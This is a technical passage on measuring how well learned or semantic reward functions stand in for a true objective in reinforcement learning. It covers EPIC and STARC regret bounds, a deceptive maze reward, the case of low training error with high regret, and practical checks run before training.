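The main theorem limits the regret, which is the return the agent loses by following the best policy for the substitute reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

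regret ≤ 16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K reflects how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two best policies make. If either policy makes a transition that the distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the bound fails. The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, and a continuous version needs an additional smoothness assumption.

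The bound is also loose. If every reward is 1 or −1 and γ = 0.99, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the agent can lose at most 200. Even when K takes its lowest possible value, 1, the bound is 1,600·D. This is informative only if it is below 200, which requires D below 0.125 and therefore a correlation above 0.97.

Gleave and colleagues tested the coverage condition with a maze reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares Mirage with two rewards learned from data. Distances are in thousandths, and the last column gives the true return of an agent trained on each reward.

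| Reward | Distance, random runs | Distance, expert runs | Distance, mixed runs | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's runs, Mirage was indistinguishable from the true reward. On random runs, it appeared better than both learned rewards, even though they trained good agents and Mirage did not. Only the mixture revealed Mirage's flaw, because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and random actions then moved it off the direct path. The pendulum's published τ resembles the column for expert runs.

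Rocamonde and colleagues applied EPIC to a semantic reward, the CLIP score. They used human labels of goal and non-goal images in place of the true reward. The EPIC distance between the CLIP score and these labels was a useful guide to how well policies trained on the score performed.

### STARC: bounds in both directions

According to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), EPIC's bound is also weak because it grows with the size of the rewards rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. Even when the distance is small, the bound may therefore allow a loss as large as that whole range. The EPIC distance can also be positive between two rewards that rank every policy identically.

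STARC is a family of distances that also take account of how the system moves from state to state. One version replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γ·V(S′) − V(s)]

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy and S′ is the next state. The result is how much better action a is than that policy's usual behaviour in state s. STARC then scales both adjusted rewards to the same size and measures the distance d between them.

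If the substitute reward rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, switching from policy 1 to policy 2 lowers the true return by at most U·W·d, where W is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns. For at least one such pair of policies, the loss is at least L·W·d. The constants U and L don't depend on which two rewards the engineer compares. A small d is therefore necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, though a particular agent may lose much less. The proofs require finite sets of states and actions and a fixed system. An engineer who changes the motor or the fluid has to recompute the distance d, whereas EPIC's distance doesn't depend on how the system moves.

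Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, and the matching STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. Distances were harder to estimate in continuous control. For a simulated robot arm, sampling gave a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct value is 0. The estimated distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller peak at the wrong target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for a reversed one. These estimates rank the candidates sensibly but are too inaccurate to use in the bound.

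EPIC and STARC distances both require the true reward, and an engineer who has it can train on it directly. The distances are therefore most useful for testing a method on systems with a known objective before applying it to a system without one.

### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still produce the worst possible policy. Marklund and colleagues proved this for their three-state cycle, which has a common waiting state, an unpleasant intermediate state and a valuable goal. If the people comparing states judge each one by where it leads rather than by its immediate reward, the reward with the lowest training loss equals each state's long-run value plus a constant.

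With a goal reward of 100 and an average wait of 100 steps, the fitted reward is about 0 in the common state, 97 in the intermediate state and 99 at the goal. The agent can't stay at the goal, but it can stay in the intermediate state and collect a fitted reward of 97 per step, compared with about 2 per step for completing the cycle. It therefore stays in the intermediate state, where its true reward is −1 per step.

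Language-model judges may cause the same problem, since the rewards that Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues learned from preferences often correlated with estimated future return. An agent could then get more reward for holding a key than for opening the door. Using the same scores as a potential function to shape the true reward would leave the best policy unchanged.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by its prediction error on existing data. The paper's bounds on the loss depend on the shape of the reward around its maximum, which has little effect on a correlation over all states.

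### Checks before training

Scoring a sentence takes far less computation than training an agent, so an engineer can look for many of these faults before training. A good first step is to vary one quantity at a time and plot the score. For Rocamonde and colleagues' car on a hill, such plots matched the training results. With the original graphics, the score peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way there, and training failed. With realistic textures and the neutral-sentence correction, the score rose as the car neared the summit, and agents succeeded every time at most of the correction strengths tested.

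The sweep should include both negative and positive values, because the two embedding models that Opitz and Michail examined most closely put negative and positive measurements into roughly separate groups. That separation makes sense for positions on a line, but not for a pendulum, whose mirror-image positions should score alike. Sweeping one variable at a time will also miss bad combinations of angle and speed, so the full grid of a million sentences is worth scoring for the pendulum.

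With the full grid, the engineer can find the highest score and check whether it belongs to the intended state. If it doesn't, they can then check whether the agent could reach the highest-scoring state and stay there. For a small system with a simulator, a planning algorithm can directly compute the best policy for the table of scores. This separates faults in the reward from failures in training, which Liang and colleagues' comparisons could not do.

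A search for bad states with high scores needs a physical definition of "acceptable", such as an angle error below 0.1 radians. A useful figure is the margin:

m = lowest score of an acceptable state − highest score of an unacceptable state

If the scores in the 100-state example run from 100 down to 1 and the best ten states count as acceptable, a correct ranking gives m = 91 − 90 = 1. Wrongly ranking state 100 first barely lowers τ, but it makes the margin negative, with m = 90 − 100 = −10. When there are too many states to list, an optimisation algorithm can search for unacceptable states with high scores. Recorded runs also help, provided they include random and failed behaviour as well as expert behaviour.

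The engineer should then reword the goal and repeat the test. Changing "upright" to "vertical", or metres to centimetres, doesn't change the physical target, so the best state should stay the same and the margin should stay positive. Encoders often fail such tests. Opitz and Michail found that phrases for the same quantity in different units, such as metres and centimetres, had similarities well below 1. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the agreement dropped sharply as the quantities grew.

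The last check compares the semantic reward with the physical objective. Before training, the engineer can total the semantic reward over recorded runs and see whether the physically better runs score higher. During training, the engineer can log both measures to see when one improves while the other gets worse. Training with several random seeds makes it more likely that a run will reveal a hidden high-scoring state.

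Where no sensor measures the objective, people can compare runs instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes showing them runs of a trusted policy next to runs of an agent trained on the current reward, then correcting the reward to fit their choices. The comparisons therefore cover the states that this agent has learned to seek. The paper's analysis suggests that these pairs can be nearly as informative as those earlier methods select, if the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.
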